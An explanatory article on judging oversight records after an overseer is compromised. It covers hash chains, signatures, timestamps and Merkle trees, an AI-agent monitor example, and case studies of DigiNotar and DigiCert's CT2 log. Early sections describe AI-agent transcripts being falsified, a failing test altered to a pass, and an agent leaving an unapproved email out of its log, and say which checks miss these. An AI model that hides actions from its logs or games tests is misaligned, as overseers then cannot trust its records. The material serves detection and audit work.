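# Distrusting oversight records after the overseer has been compromised

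## Oversight records and what compromise does to them

An overseer is a person or system that watches, records, signs or grades what another does, and an oversight record is anything the overseer leaves behind as evidence of past behavior. Examples include log entries, digital signatures, laboratory results and the stored transcripts of AI agents. People who were not present use these records to find out what happened, and lawmakers increasingly require them. Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically, from December 2027 for one group of systems and from August 2028 for another. However, Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that the Act does not specify which records would settle a given claim. An overseer is compromised when someone or something other than the honest overseer could create, change, suppress or distort its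 records. When a compromise is discovered, there are usually older records on file, and somebody has to decide what they are still worth as evidence.

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to handle customer refunds and a separate program, the monitor, to read the agent's activity and flag what looks wrong. For seven months, the monitor files a signed report every day and never flags a problem. Then an engineer discovers that an outsider has had control of the monitor's server, and nobody knows when that control began.

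After learning that an intruder had access to the monitor, the investigator can no longer assume that the monitor wrote the reports, that it wrote them on the dates they carry, that no alarms are missing, or that it was reading the agent's real activity when it made its judgments. Any one of these assumptions could be false while the others are true. The intruder may also have wanted only the computing power and never touched the records. The discovery alone does not show what the intruder did or whether the agent misbehaved.

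### The tools that protect a record

A log is a list of entries, usually one per event and in order. Without added protection, anyone who can write to the file can edit it, and careful reading often fails to reveal the edits. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, took 115 transcripts of AI coding agents, altered one item in a copy of each, and asked readers whether the record they were shown had been altered. One AI model caught 49% of the altered copies and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Another caught 85% but wrongly flagged 42% of the originals. Human readers, three to a transcript and deciding by majority, caught 37%. The team had screened the alterations until a strong model could not pick out the altered copy even with the original beside it, so cruder alterations would presumably be easier to catch.

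A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from data of any length. Anyone can recompute it, changing one character produces a different value, and designers assume that nobody can find two inputs with the same value. A hash kept somewhere safe will show whether a file has changed, but it is much less useful if kept next to the file, because whoever edits the file can compute a new hash and replace the old one.

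A hash chain links the entries of a log, an idea that *NovaFabric* (2026) traces to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents. In the version that *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes, the hash of each entry covers the hash before it, a running number and the entry's own content:

hash of entry *i* = SHA-256(hash of entry *i* − 1, *i*, content of entry *i*)

If someone edits entry 40, its hash changes and no longer matches the value stored in entry 41. A verifier recomputes the chain from the beginning and reports the first mismatch. But a person who can rewrite entry 40 and everything after it can also recompute every later hash, and the new chain will verify. Removing entries from the end is even easier. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for genetic designs, notes that every prefix of a valid chain is also valid, so a log missing its last hundred entries looks exactly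 like a shorter log. To detect either change, somebody else must already hold the latest hash and the number of entries. An anchor is a copy or fingerprint of this kind that a separate party has held since before the compromise.

Some loggers mix a secret key into each hash so that an outsider cannot recompute the chain. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tried five kinds of tampering on such a log, a hundred times each, and the check caught all 500 attempts. But the tamperer in those trials did not have the key, so detection was nearly guaranteed. The result does not carry over to an intruder who has taken control of the machine where the key is stored.

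A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer computes the signature from the message with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that someone or something applied the private key to exactly this message. It doesn't prove that the key's owner did the signing, or that the signing happened on the date in the message. A thief with the key can produce signatures that verify just as the owner's do. The signer also chooses the date, so the thief can sign a message today and date it last March. Barker (2009), in *Recommendation for Digital Signature Timeliness*, a guideline from the US standards agency NIST, warns that a signing time inside a signed message gives no assurance unless there is separate reason to trust it.

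Timestamps can supply the missing date. A timestamping authority, a separate party with a reliable clock, receives the hash of some data, adds the time, signs the two together and returns the result as a token. Under the protocol in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), the authority never sees the data, so a token proves that the data existed by a certain time, not that it is true. Two tokens can show that a signature was made between two times, a method Barker works through in detail. The signer gets a token at 10:00 and includes it in the message, so the signature must have been made after 10:00. The signer then gets a token for the signed message at 10:05, so the signature must have been made before then. The signature can still be trusted if the signer's key is stolen later, because the thief cannot get a token dated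 10:05.

Adams and colleagues hold that if someone steals the authority's own key, no token signed with it can be trusted any longer. They mention two possible remedies: the authority's audit trail of the tokens it issued, which may help to separate genuine tokens from backdated ones, and a token for the same data from a different authority.

A Merkle tree serves the same purpose as a hash chain but has much shorter proofs. The log's software hashes each entry, then hashes the results together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains, the root. The operator signs the root together with the number of entries and the time to produce the signed tree head. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), a specification for public logs of website certificates, gives an example with seven entries. To confirm that the fourth entry is in the log, someone who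 holds the tree head needs only three more hashes: one for the third entry, one for the first two entries combined, and one for the last three combined. Hashing these together with the fourth entry, in the right order, must give the root. Another short proof shows that a newer tree still contains an older one unchanged. When the log grows from four entries to seven, this proof is a single hash.

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimated that proving that one event is in a log of 80 million events might take 800 megabytes with a classic hash chain, while their tree did it in 3 kilobytes. They argue that tampering with a log that nobody examines will go unnoticed whatever its structure, so a log's security depends partly on how easy it is to check.

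An operator can also show different trees to different people. In *Certificate Transparency*, the earlier version of the specification, Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013) were confident that comparing roots would catch this and remove the need to trust a log blindly. The later version is more cautious, leaving the means of comparison out of scope and concluding that, until they exist, users must treat each log as a trusted third party. A signed tree head is therefore most useful when several parties hold copies and compare them.

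### Four effects of a compromise

An intruder on the monitor's server could add a false record, such as a clean report for a day when the monitor was off. They could also change a true record, delete an alarm from the log, or block the alarm before it got there. Or they could distort what gets recorded by feeding the monitor a tidied-up version of the agent's activity, so that it accurately reports on false input. The tools differ in which of these kinds of tampering they can reveal.

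| Tool | False record added | True record changed | Record removed or suppressed | Recording distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain stored with the log | Only in the middle, and only if the forger cannot recompute the chain | Only if the forger cannot recompute the chain | Only in the middle, and only if the forger cannot recompute the chain | No |
| Signature on each entry | Only if the forger lacks the key | Only if the forger lacks the key | No | No |
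| Timestamp from a separate authority | Exposes backdating, where genuine records should carry a timestamp | Yes, if the change came after the timestamp | No | No |
| Merkle tree whose signed head others hold | Yes, among the entries the head covers | Yes, among the entries the head covers | Yes for entries the head covers, no for events that never entered the log | No |
| Independent record of the same event | Yes, as an entry with no counterpart | Yes, as a mismatch | Yes, as a missing entry | Yes, if it draws on a source the distortion did not reach |

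An independent record is evidence of the same event from a system the compromise did not reach. Zhao illustrates its value with an invented case in which an agent's signed, hash-chained log passes verification and lists three emails. The company's mail gateway, which every outgoing message must pass through, shows four from the agent's account. The log may have lost an entry, the agent may have sent the fourth email by some other route, or a person may have been using the same account. Verifying the log again would not show which of these happened.

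Zhao also proves that no better seal would help. Suppose the agent sends two approved emails in one world, and in a second world sends the same two plus an unapproved third, which it leaves out of its log. The log and its signatures are identical in both worlds, so any rule that uses only the log must give the same verdict in both. If that verdict is "every email had approval", it is wrong in the second world.

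Dai and colleagues showed the same thing with working software. They added a hash chain to a harness, the program that runs an AI agent and writes its transcript, and then made the harness falsify the transcript while writing it. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs, but a ledger they kept outside the harness exposed the falsification in each one.

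Distortion is harder to catch because it can also contaminate the second record, the ledger of messages to and from the model. In a further experiment, the team changed the output of a failing software test to a pass before it reached the model or the transcript, so the ledger recorded the false output too. A separate log of the programs running on the machine had captured the test's exit code, and this log contradicted the transcript in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide.

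Records can also have gaps without an intruder. The team ran SWE-agent, a widely used harness, without modification. In 19 of 28 runs, the saved transcript lacked some of the model's tool calls because SWE-agent discards replies it rejects. A missing entry is a reason to look further, but by itself it is fairly weak evidence of tampering.

### A broken key, a broken store and a broken monitor

An overseer can be compromised in quite different ways. A thief who copies the signing key and gets nothing else can forge records that verify, with any date they like, but cannot delete the genuine ones. Telling the two apart requires timestamps, anchors or some other list of what the overseer really signed.

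An intruder who controls only the log store, with the signing key on another machine, can delete entries or cut the log short but cannot write new ones that carry a valid signature. The surviving entries keep most of their value as evidence, but the absence of an entry is now very weak evidence that nothing happened. If the log shows no alarms in May, for example, the intruder may have deleted them. The intruder may also be an insider. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) observes that the integrity checks on Amazon's cloud logs rely on trusting Amazon as the operator, an assumption that fails if the operator is a party to the dispute.

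A broken monitor can produce wrong reports even when the signatures are genuine, the dates are correct and the log is complete. Cryptography does not help, because it protects a record only from the moment of writing, and the error came earlier. Crosby and Wallach acknowledge that a malicious client could insert garbage into their log, and that the log would preserve it unaltered. The remedy is re-verification, which means establishing the past fact again without relying on the compromised overseer.

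In the refund example, one server ran the monitor, stored the reports and held the key, so the investigator has to allow for all of this at once. Systems are often set up this way because it is convenient.

### What an investigator has to establish

Sorting the old records requires knowing when the compromise began and ended, which records it could have affected, and what other evidence exists of the same events.

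The start and end dates of the compromise define the suspect window, the period in which the overseer may have been compromised and its records cannot be accepted without further checks. The day of discovery shows only that the compromise had started by then, and the logs that would date the break-in are often on the machine the intruder controlled. Forward security, the property that a key stolen today cannot be used to forge records of earlier periods, protects entries from before the break-in. It does not show when the logger was compromised, and Crosby and Wallach criticize the approach for this reason. The end of the window can also be hard to establish. Removing an intruder from a server ends their control of the store and the monitor, but a copied key still works elsewhere until everyone stops accepting it. Without forward security, a thief can also backdate signatures, so a stolen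 key casts doubt even on signatures dated well before the theft.

Which records an intruder could have interfered with depends on how the system was built. The investigator has to follow each kind of record from the program that wrote it, through whatever signed it, to the place that stored it, and check at each step whether the intruder could have interfered. Usually the investigator can establish only that interference was possible. That makes a record weaker evidence, but not necessarily worthless.

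An anchor shows that a record has not changed since somebody deposited the copy. If the monitor was already reading false input by then, the anchor preserves a false report. An independent record gives separate evidence of the event itself, and comparing the two accounts can work well. Dai and colleagues tested this on transcripts from a model that had played no part in designing the checks. By comparing each transcript with their outside ledger, they found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 untouched transcripts, though the agents' tasks lasted seven minutes at most. Whoever ran the experiment controlled the ledger, so they also retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls, which matched byte for byte. The refund company's bank statements similarly show which refunds left the account, whatever happened on the monitor's server, but not which refunds the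 agent tried and failed to make, or its reasons for any of them. For those, the investigator may have only the monitor's reports.

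## DigiNotar, 2011: logs kept on the servers that were broken into

When a browser opens a secure connection, the website presents a certificate, a signed statement that a certain public key belongs to a certain name, such as google.com. The signer is a certificate authority, a company that browsers trust to check identities. Browsers come with a list of these authorities and normally accept any of them for any website, so an attacker who can make one authority sign at will can pose as almost any site. To read a victim's traffic, the attacker must also steer it to their own machine. The victim's browser shows nothing wrong during this man-in-the-middle attack.

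DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that began in 1998 as a collaboration of notaries. It sold website certificates, issued "qualified" certificates for electronic signatures with the same legal force as handwritten ones, and supplied the Dutch government with certificates for services such as citizen login and vehicle registration. It kept its signing keys in a separate hardware module that never released them. But software on eight servers could use the module to sign certificates, and the same servers kept the logs of what they had issued.

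### From the break-in to the loss of trust

*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the final report by the security company Fox-IT, reconstructs the intrusion from about 400 disk images. The intruder entered DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June 2011, reached the protected network that held the authority servers on 1 July, and tried to make certificates the next day. The intruder first succeeded on 10 July and had made 283 false certificates by midnight, then made another 124 on 18 July and 124 more on 20 July.

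On 19 July, after repairing a routine test that had stopped working, DigiNotar's staff found that the certificates issued did not match the administrative records in the back office. According to Fox-IT's interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), the staff then revoked the false certificates they could find, in batches of 128, 129 and 75. By the end of July they believed they had contained the break-in. They told neither the browser makers nor the government.

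DigiNotar had missed a certificate for `*.google.com`, which covers every Google subdomain. From 4 August somebody used it on a large scale against people in Iran. On 28 August one of those people posted on a Google support forum about a warning from Chrome, which ran an extra check on Google's certificates. The German government's computer emergency team alerted its Dutch counterpart. DigiNotar revoked the certificate on 29 August and called in Fox-IT the next day.

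DigiNotar was still reassuring its customers at that point. In notices of 30 August, translated in *DigiNotar breach* (Frantzen, 2011), the company wrote that the intruder had misused only one of its many signing authorities and that browser warnings about its certificates were wrong in 99.9% of cases. A list published on 4 September showed false certificates from six of them. By then Fox-IT had reported that it could not rule out false government certificates. In the night of 2 to 3 September, the interior minister withdrew the state's trust in DigiNotar and announced that the state was taking over its operations. Most browser makers that still trusted the company then dropped it. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September.

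In both reports, Fox-IT counted 531 false certificates. They carried 53 different names, 46 of them domain names and seven the names of certificate authorities. (IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* gives 344 domain names, but that is the number of certificates with a domain name on them.) Browsers at 298,140 internet addresses checked the Google certificate with DigiNotar, which confirmed that it was valid. Hoogstraaten and colleagues placed 95% of these addresses in Iran, while the interim report had put more than 99% there. The rest were mostly proxies and similar relays, which people in Iran may well have been using. The number of addresses is a very rough count of people, since several users can share an address and some older browsers never checked.

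### What a tampered log can still show

The intruder had full administrative rights on the certificate authority's servers. The investigators found more false certificates listed in the logs than in the certificate databases, which was good evidence that somebody had deleted database records. The serial number of the Google certificate survived only in a deleted file that the investigators recovered from the disk.

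Because the logs were kept on the servers that were broken into, Hoogstraaten and colleagues reasoned that suspicious entries could support inconclusive observations about what the intruder had done, but that the absence of such entries could not show that nothing had happened. Most of their conclusions depend on this rule.

The two halves of the rule differ because an intruder has more reason to delete incriminating entries than to forge them. An entry recording a certificate for `*.google.com` that Google never requested is hard to explain unless somebody made one. A forger could have planted it, but would have had little reason to. A clean log is weak evidence because it would look the same whether the intruder left the server alone or used it and then deleted the traces. Here it is perhaps slight evidence that the server was left alone, since this intruder left behind 531 entries and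 a boastful message in a script, and does not seem to have deleted traces thoroughly. But nobody could say whether they had been more careful on the servers that mattered more to them.

The software signed blocks of log entries, and when a DigiNotar employee checked the signatures, only two files failed, both from one server. But valid signatures did not show that a log was complete. On the server for government and qualified certificates, every file passed, yet the log had an eight-hour gap in the early morning of 2 July, when the intruder had presumably switched logging off. Hoogstraaten and colleagues could not rule out another method that would leave no gap. The intruder could have backed up the database and logs, issued some certificates, and then restored the backup. The restored log would be a genuine older log, so all its signatures would still be valid.

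To issue false certificates, an intruder also needed an active key. The hardware module would sign for an authority only after an employee had activated that authority's key with a smartcard, so an offline record of when the cards were in use could have cleared some authorities. DigiNotar had no such record. The module's own log was lost whenever the machine was turned off, and DigiNotar had not followed the manufacturer's advice to store a copy on a separate server. On six of the eight servers, the suspect logs indicated that keys had been active, because they recorded the software automatically signing lists of revoked certificates, which it could not do otherwise.

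The investigators cleared only the authority that issued certificates for card payments in shops. They relied on DigiNotar's statement that this authority's smartcard had been in a vault throughout the intrusion, where someone working over the network could not reach it.

### Certificates without a record

DigiNotar's certificate software stored issued certificates in one database file and serial numbers in another. To look for certificates missing from the records, the investigators collected every copy of both files for each server, including deleted copies they could recover, and listed the serial numbers that matched no certificate.

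| Server | False certificates in the log | Serial numbers with no certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Public-CA | 446 | 203 |
| Relation-CA | 85 | 0 |
| Taxi-CA | 0 | 24 |
| Root-CA | 0 | 7 |
| Qualified-CA (government and qualified certificates) | 0 | 2 |
| Three other servers | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 531 | 236 |

Three servers whose logs recorded no false certificates had 33 serial numbers that nobody could account for. Two of these were on the government server. In the interim report, Prins pointed out that this server's logs passed verification and that there was no sign of deleted log files, but because of the two numbers he could not rule out false government certificates.

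An unmatched number could come from a false certificate, but also from a software fault or an issuing process that somebody stopped partway. Hoogstraaten and colleagues thought it plausible that most or all of the 236 came from false certificates, partly because browsers had sent queries about five of them, including the one for the Google certificate.

The full number of false certificates stayed unknown, partly because the records could not be joined. The investigators did not find 198 of the false certificates listed in the logs, all on Public-CA, and so had no serial numbers for them. They could not pair these with the 203 unmatched serial numbers from the same server, because the logs recorded names but not serial numbers, the database listed the unmatched numbers without names, and nothing showed when the software had stored each number. The team also recognized false certificates by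 their implausible names, so the count of 531 would have missed any made out to an ordinary Dutch company. Browsers had also sent queries about four further serial numbers that appeared in none of the recovered databases. Those may have belonged to certificates that left no trace at DigiNotar, or somebody may have been sending made-up queries.

### Turning the status list around

Browsers can check whether an authority has revoked a certificate by sending its serial number to the authority's status service. DigiNotar's service answered "revoked" if the number was on its list of bad certificates and normally answered "good" for any other number, even one DigiNotar had no record of issuing. Prins notes that this was the standard behavior. It works as long as the authority knows which certificates it has signed, but DigiNotar did not, and it could not list a certificate without knowing its serial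 number.

On 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar reversed the rule, so that the service answered "good" only for serial numbers that matched the back-office records and "revoked" for everything else. This in effect revoked false certificates that nobody had found yet, so the investigators could protect people before they had finished counting. Frantzen's *DigiNotar audit* (2011) adds that, as a result, the published lists of revoked certificates were no longer enough and software had to query the service itself.

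The change did not protect programs that never check a certificate's status, and Prins warned that a thorough attacker could get around Fox-IT's monitoring of the queries. The list of good certificates was also open to some doubt, since the intruder had reached servers in DigiNotar's administrative system too. A more basic weakness is that the query contains only a serial number. Hoogstraaten and colleagues thought the software might have been able to issue a certificate with the same serial number and dates as a genuine one, differing only in its key. The service would have returned "good" for both. The new rule also came too late for the people in Iran whose mail and passwords the attacker may already have had.

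### The case for distrusting everything

The possibility of such look-alikes was also the main technical argument for rejecting all of DigiNotar's certificates, including those dated before June. If the intruder could backdate certificates, one dated 2010 might have been issued in July 2011. The public certificate logs described in the next section, which could have helped show when a certificate was issued, did not yet exist.

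Some people were less worried about false dates. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, at first used 1 July as a cutoff and did not let users bypass its block on certificates issued after that date. In the comments below Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011), Mozilla employee Daniel Veditz defended the cutoff, saying that there was some evidence for it and that the dates in this attack were probably reliable. He added that the first examination had missed a batch of certificates, so the second might have missed some too.

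In its post, Mozilla gave three reasons for removing DigiNotar altogether: the company had kept quiet for six weeks, nobody knew how many false certificates existed, and attackers were already using them. Mozilla had briefly exempted the government certificates, after the Dutch response team judged that DigiNotar issued them separately and that the intruder had not reached them. The government withdrew that judgment within days, and Mozilla dropped the exemption. The interior minister, Piet Hein Donner, defended the strict approach during question time in the Dutch parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Vragenuur*, 2011). He said there might be only 2% uncertainty, but that was enough for the government to conclude with full certainty that the certificates were no longer reliable.

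This was a reasonable way to treat certificates that browsers would keep accepting, since one undetected forgery could harm many people and an honest customer could buy a replacement. But replacements took time, and DigiNotar had tens of thousands of certificates in use, many of them in automatic connections between computers at tax offices, courts, municipalities and companies. Two Dutch ministers warned in a letter to parliament of 5 September, *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)* (2011), that cutting these off abruptly could cause serious disruption.

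After publicly renouncing DigiNotar, the government tried to delay the consequences. Microsoft planned to release an update on 6 September that would make Windows reject all DigiNotar certificates. According to the Inspectie Veiligheid en Justitie's *Evaluatie van de rijkscrisisorganisatie tijdens de DigiNotar-crisis*, an official review of the crisis response, Microsoft was reluctant to delay it, partly because it feared falling behind other companies that were already blocking the certificates. On the morning of 5 September, it agreed to make the update optional in the Netherlands for a week and automatic from 13 September. Officials used the time to find out who depended on DigiNotar. Lawyers alone had about 13,000 certificates to replace, and seven teams of specialists went to help municipalities.

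A Dutch reader commenting on Frantzen's summary called the delay totally irresponsible, since attackers held more than 500 false certificates and Dutch users would be exposed to them for longer. The reader argued that institutions that feared disruption could block the update themselves. That would have made those institutions responsible for avoiding disruption, but according to the review, some municipalities did not always know what they had to do. The ministers had seen no sign of false certificates being used against people in the Netherlands, but this was little reassurance because so much had gone unrecorded.

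The disruption was modest. The Dutch trade magazine Computable reported that, according to the cabinet, a few municipalities had limited trouble with their online counters and a new on-board computer for taxis was delayed by about six months. DigiNotar's government and qualified certificates were revoked on 28 September, and most of the others on 1 November. The tax administration kept some in use with extra precautions and accepted the remaining risk.

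The ministers told parliament in a letter that all DigiNotar certificates had to go, but that this did not mean every past transaction made with them had been compromised. They were surely right about most old transactions. But the letter gave no method for telling a genuine old signature from a forged one, and if the intruder could copy serial numbers and dates, the certificate alone would not have been enough to distinguish them.

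## DigiCert's certificate log, 2020: choosing a cut-off date

Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs meant to alert people to false certificates in their names, like those made at DigiNotar. It cannot stop a certificate authority from signing a false certificate, but browsers such as Chrome reject certificates without evidence of logging, which makes a false one hard to use in secret. The operator of a log therefore oversees the certificate authorities. In May 2020 somebody broke into CT2, a log run by the certificate authority DigiCert.

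### From a certificate to a signed tree head

In the specification by Laurie and colleagues, the authority usually sends the log a precertificate before issuing the certificate. The precertificate is a signed draft with a deliberate defect that makes browsers refuse it. The log's software checks that the draft comes from a recognized authority and immediately returns a signed certificate timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate to the log within a fixed period, the maximum merge delay. The timestamp identifies the log, gives the time by the log's own clock, and carries a signature over that time and the certificate's contents. The authority embeds timestamps from several logs in the finished certificate. A website can also send timestamps separately when a browser connects.

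The software then adds new entries to a Merkle tree in batches and signs a new tree head for the whole log with the same key it uses to sign the promises. Outsiders download the entries and check them against the tree head, and website owners can search the entries for certificates they never requested.

A browser sees only the promise. *Opt-in SCT Auditing* (Stark and Thompson, 2020), a Chrome design document, explained that Chrome checked that each promise was properly signed but not that the certificate was in the log. Somebody with a log's key could therefore sign a promise for a certificate the log had never received. They would still have to get a false certificate elsewhere, because a log's key cannot sign certificates.

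### The break-in and DigiCert's two lines

DigiCert managed CT2's servers with Salt, a program that sends commands from one central machine to many others. A recently disclosed flaw in Salt let anyone who could connect to the central machine give commands without logging in. CT2's central machine was open to the public internet because the hosting company had offered no private network when DigiCert set up the log. CT2 was old by then, and according to DigiCert's *Moving forward* (2020), the company had planned to stop signing with it on 1 May but postponed this after feedback from the industry.

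The intruder got in at 19:00 on Saturday 2 May. DigiCert found out the next day, and Rowley (2020) reported it in *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability*, a post to the public mailing list on Chrome's logging policy. At first the company called any promise issued after 19:00 suspect. Less than two hours later, Rowley moved the cut-off back to 17:00:02, the time of the last known good tree head, because promises issued after that did not appear in any tree signed before the compromise.

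The new cut-off meant distrusting promises from two hours when, as far as anyone knew, the key was still safe. Moving it was still the right decision, because a genuine promise issued at 6 pm looks exactly like one that a thief signs a week later and dates 6 pm, and nobody can use a tree head from before the break-in to tell them apart.

However, Rowley also wrote that this head "was published at 5:00:00 on Sunday, May 3", which would be ten hours or more after the break-in, and nobody in the thread explains this. It may be a slip for Saturday. The date inside the head cannot settle the question, because a thief with the key could have signed a false date. A copy that an outsider had downloaded before 7 pm on Saturday would settle it, but nobody in the thread produced one. DigiCert's public statement also puts the cut-off at 5 pm Mountain Daylight Time, while Rowley insisted on Mountain Standard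 Time, a difference of an hour.

Rowley thought the intruder had not taken the key, because they had been running other services on the machines, had made their presence obvious, and would have needed to know the system to request the key from the central machine. But DigiCert had no proof of this, so it assumed the intruder had the key.

Matt Palmer, another participant, asked whether Salt could record the commands that outsiders gave it, which might have settled the question. Palmer also asked whether DigiCert used Salt for its other logs or had the same people build them. Several participants objected that questions about staff were an attempt to assign blame, and nobody answered either question about Salt. Rowley had already written that the other logs ran on separate systems, but people outside DigiCert had little evidence for this beyond the company's own statement.

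DigiCert could assume the key was compromised without causing much disruption, because other logs were ready to take over and nearly all existing certificates would keep working.

### Chrome's later cut-off

On 6 May, O'Brien (2020) announced in *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2* that Chrome would retire CT2 from 19 May. Chrome requires each certificate to have promises from several logs, at least one of them in good standing when the browser checks. After retirement, CT2 could no longer meet the second requirement. CT2 promises embedded in certificates would still count toward the required number if they were dated before 00:00:40 UTC on 4 May, when the log stopped accepting certificates. Websites that sent CT2's promises separately had to replace them by 19 May, but did not need new certificates.

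O'Brien explained that Chrome cannot tell whether a log misbehaved by accident or on purpose, so it treats nearly every failure as intentional. The requirement for several promises is meant to make such a failure tolerable. Removing CT2 from Chrome's list altogether would have made millions of certificates fail.

Corey Bonnell, a reader of the list, noticed that Chrome's cut-off was a day and 38 seconds later than DigiCert's, which was 00:00:02 UTC on 3 May. Chrome would therefore count promises from that day, even though a thief might have had the key for most of it. Bonnell asked whether Chrome had based its cut-off on the timing of DigiCert's announcement or had some other reason, such as evidence that the intruder had not reached the key.

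O'Brien answered that the date tells certificate authorities which promises they can rely on when they issue a certificate, and was never a judgment about when somebody misused the key. An authority that combined a promise from CT2 with one from a Google log on 3 May had followed the rules. An earlier date would have applied a stricter rule to it retroactively and broken its customers' certificates. O'Brien added that a date of 2, 4 or 19 May would have protected Chrome's users equally well, and that Chrome had chosen the earliest one that neither contradicted its policy nor broke certificates.

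Even 2 May might have been too late if the cut-off had been meant to mark the point from which the log was suspect. O'Brien mentioned in passing that one could go back months, to when DigiCert first installed the vulnerable software. The 7 pm start is the time of the only break-in DigiCert knew about.

Bonnell's concern was still reasonable. DigiCert had told authorities to replace promises from exactly those hours, and a browser that still counts them appears to treat them as trustworthy. Whether the extra day made users less safe depends on what a thief could do with the key.

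### Backdating a promise

A thief with the log's key could have backdated promises, for example by signing one on 10 May and dating it 1 May. A rule that accepts every promise dated before the cut-off would accept this one, whether the cut-off is DigiCert's or Chrome's. Moving the cut-off back a day would not prevent this, because the thief could write an earlier date.

DigiCert's cut-off date was instead useful for sorting the records of people who were telling the truth about dates. An honest authority knows when it requested a promise, so it could follow the company's advice and get another one from a different log.

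Chrome guards against backdated promises by relying on another log's clock. Sleevi (2016), in *Aligning the [EV/]CT Plan with Chrome's Implementation*, described the rule with an example four years before the break-in. Suppose Chrome disqualifies a log at time 5, and a certificate later turns up with a promise from that log dated 0 and three promises from logs in good standing, all dated 10. Chrome takes the earliest promise from a log still in good standing as the certificate's date of issue. That date is 10, which is after the disqualification, so the promise dated 0 does not count. The thief could change this result only by controlling one of the other logs. If the certificate has no promise from a log in good standing, Chrome rejects it.

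A tree head can also serve as the cut-off. If outsiders had copied the tree before the theft, every certificate in it was public by then. This holds even if an earlier, unnoticed thief had the key for months, because it depends on the outsiders' copies, not the key. To test an April-dated promise to log a certificate, an investigator asks for proof that the certificate is in the tree under that head. Nobody can produce that proof for a certificate the log never received.

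This test is inconclusive for promises made shortly before the tree head, because an honest log may take up to the maximum merge delay to add an entry. A genuine promise from Saturday afternoon could therefore also be missing from the 17:00:02 tree. The safest cut-off is whether the certificate is in that tree, which the time 17:00:02 only approximates. In a discussion that followed *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs* (DeBlasio, 2025), 24 hours comes up as the common default for the maximum delay. Chrome now also accepts logs of a newer design that must add entries within a minute.

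DigiCert did not believe that anyone had used the key to sign false promises. But Chrome was not looking certificates up in the logs when the break-in happened, and a false promise could easily have gone unnoticed, so the lack of reports is fairly weak evidence that no false promises were signed.

### One certificate before and after retirement

Suppose a shop gets a one-year certificate on 1 May 2020 with two embedded promises, one from a Google log and one from CT2. According to the source code of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, a certificate valid for less than 15 months at the time needed promises from two different logs, one run by Google and one not. At least one of the logs had to be in good standing.

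Before the retirement, both logs are in good standing and the certificate passes. After it, the code goes through these steps:

1. It ignores CT2 when dating the certificate, so the date comes from the Google log: 1 May.
2. It counts CT2's promise only if that date and the promise's own date are both before the cut-off on 4 May. They are, so the certificate still has two promises.
3. It checks that one of the promises comes from a log in good standing. The Google log is, so the certificate passes again.

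The shop doesn't have to do anything. The table compares its certificate with three others.

| Certificate | Google log's promise | CT2's promise | Before retirement | After retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's | 1 May | 1 May | Accepted | Accepted |
| Genuine, from the disputed day | 3 May | 3 May | Accepted | Accepted |
| False, made on 10 May and logged with Google | 10 May | Forged, dated 1 May | Accepted | Rejected |
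| False, never logged | None | Forged, dated 1 May | Rejected | Rejected |

Even before the retirement, a thief with only CT2's key could not have hidden a certificate from the public. The false certificate of 10 May is accepted for nine days, but only because it is in Google's log, where the domain name's owner can find it.

Bonnell asked about the second row. If Chrome had used DigiCert's cut-off, it would have rejected this genuine certificate because only one of its promises would have counted. It would also have rejected a false certificate with a real Google promise from 3 May and a forged one from CT2. Chrome's actual cut-off let such a certificate through, but the difference in protection was small because the certificate would also have been publicly visible in Google's log. If the Google log had been dishonest too, it could have dated its own promise 1 May, and neither cut-off would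 have helped. O'Brien's answer holds if one honest log is enough to expose a certificate, as Chrome's policy assumes.

Böck (2020), in *Private key of DigiCert Certificate Transparency log compromised*, a newsletter summary of the incident, concluded that when one log is compromised, there is always a second promise that is unaffected. This is correct if only one log fails, but two logs that run on the same systems could fail together, making the second promise no more reliable than the first.

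### The requirement in 2026

For certificates issued from 15 April 2022, Chrome no longer requires a Google log but requires logs from at least two different operators. O'Brien (2022), in *Chrome CT Policy Update*, explained that Chrome dropped the Google requirement because logs had become more reliable and Chrome could now audit promises and respond quickly when a log failed. The two-operator rule is partly a safeguard against an incident that affects everything one operator runs. It also means that Chrome need not rely on assurances like DigiCert's about its other three logs, because promises from two DigiCert logs are not enough by themselves.

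As of mid-2026, Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires embedded promises from two logs if a certificate is valid for up to 180 days and from three if it is valid for longer. At least one of those logs must still be in good standing when Chrome checks the certificate. Firefox's numbers are similar, according to *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy* (Wilson, 2025).

The protection against backdating is still in place, because the Chromium code skips retired logs when it looks for the earliest promise, as it did in 2020. The policy is worded more loosely. Read literally, it has Chrome take the earliest of all the promises presented, which could let a forged promise from a retired log set the date.

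Chrome now also looks for missing entries. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes a system that checks whether certificates are in the logs and whether each log's trees are consistent with one another. Audits of promises can also alert the Chrome team to incidents. A forged promise of the kind DigiCert feared is therefore more likely to be discovered than in 2020, but only if somebody uses it where an audit can detect it.

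The rules do not protect every browser. Google sends out a daily list of logs that puts retirements into effect, and a copy of Chrome that has had no new list for 70 days stops enforcing the requirement. O'Brien warned in 2020 that a certificate could stop working if both of its logs retired before it expired. Authorities could avoid this by reissuing certificates with new promises, but Chrome did not require them to.

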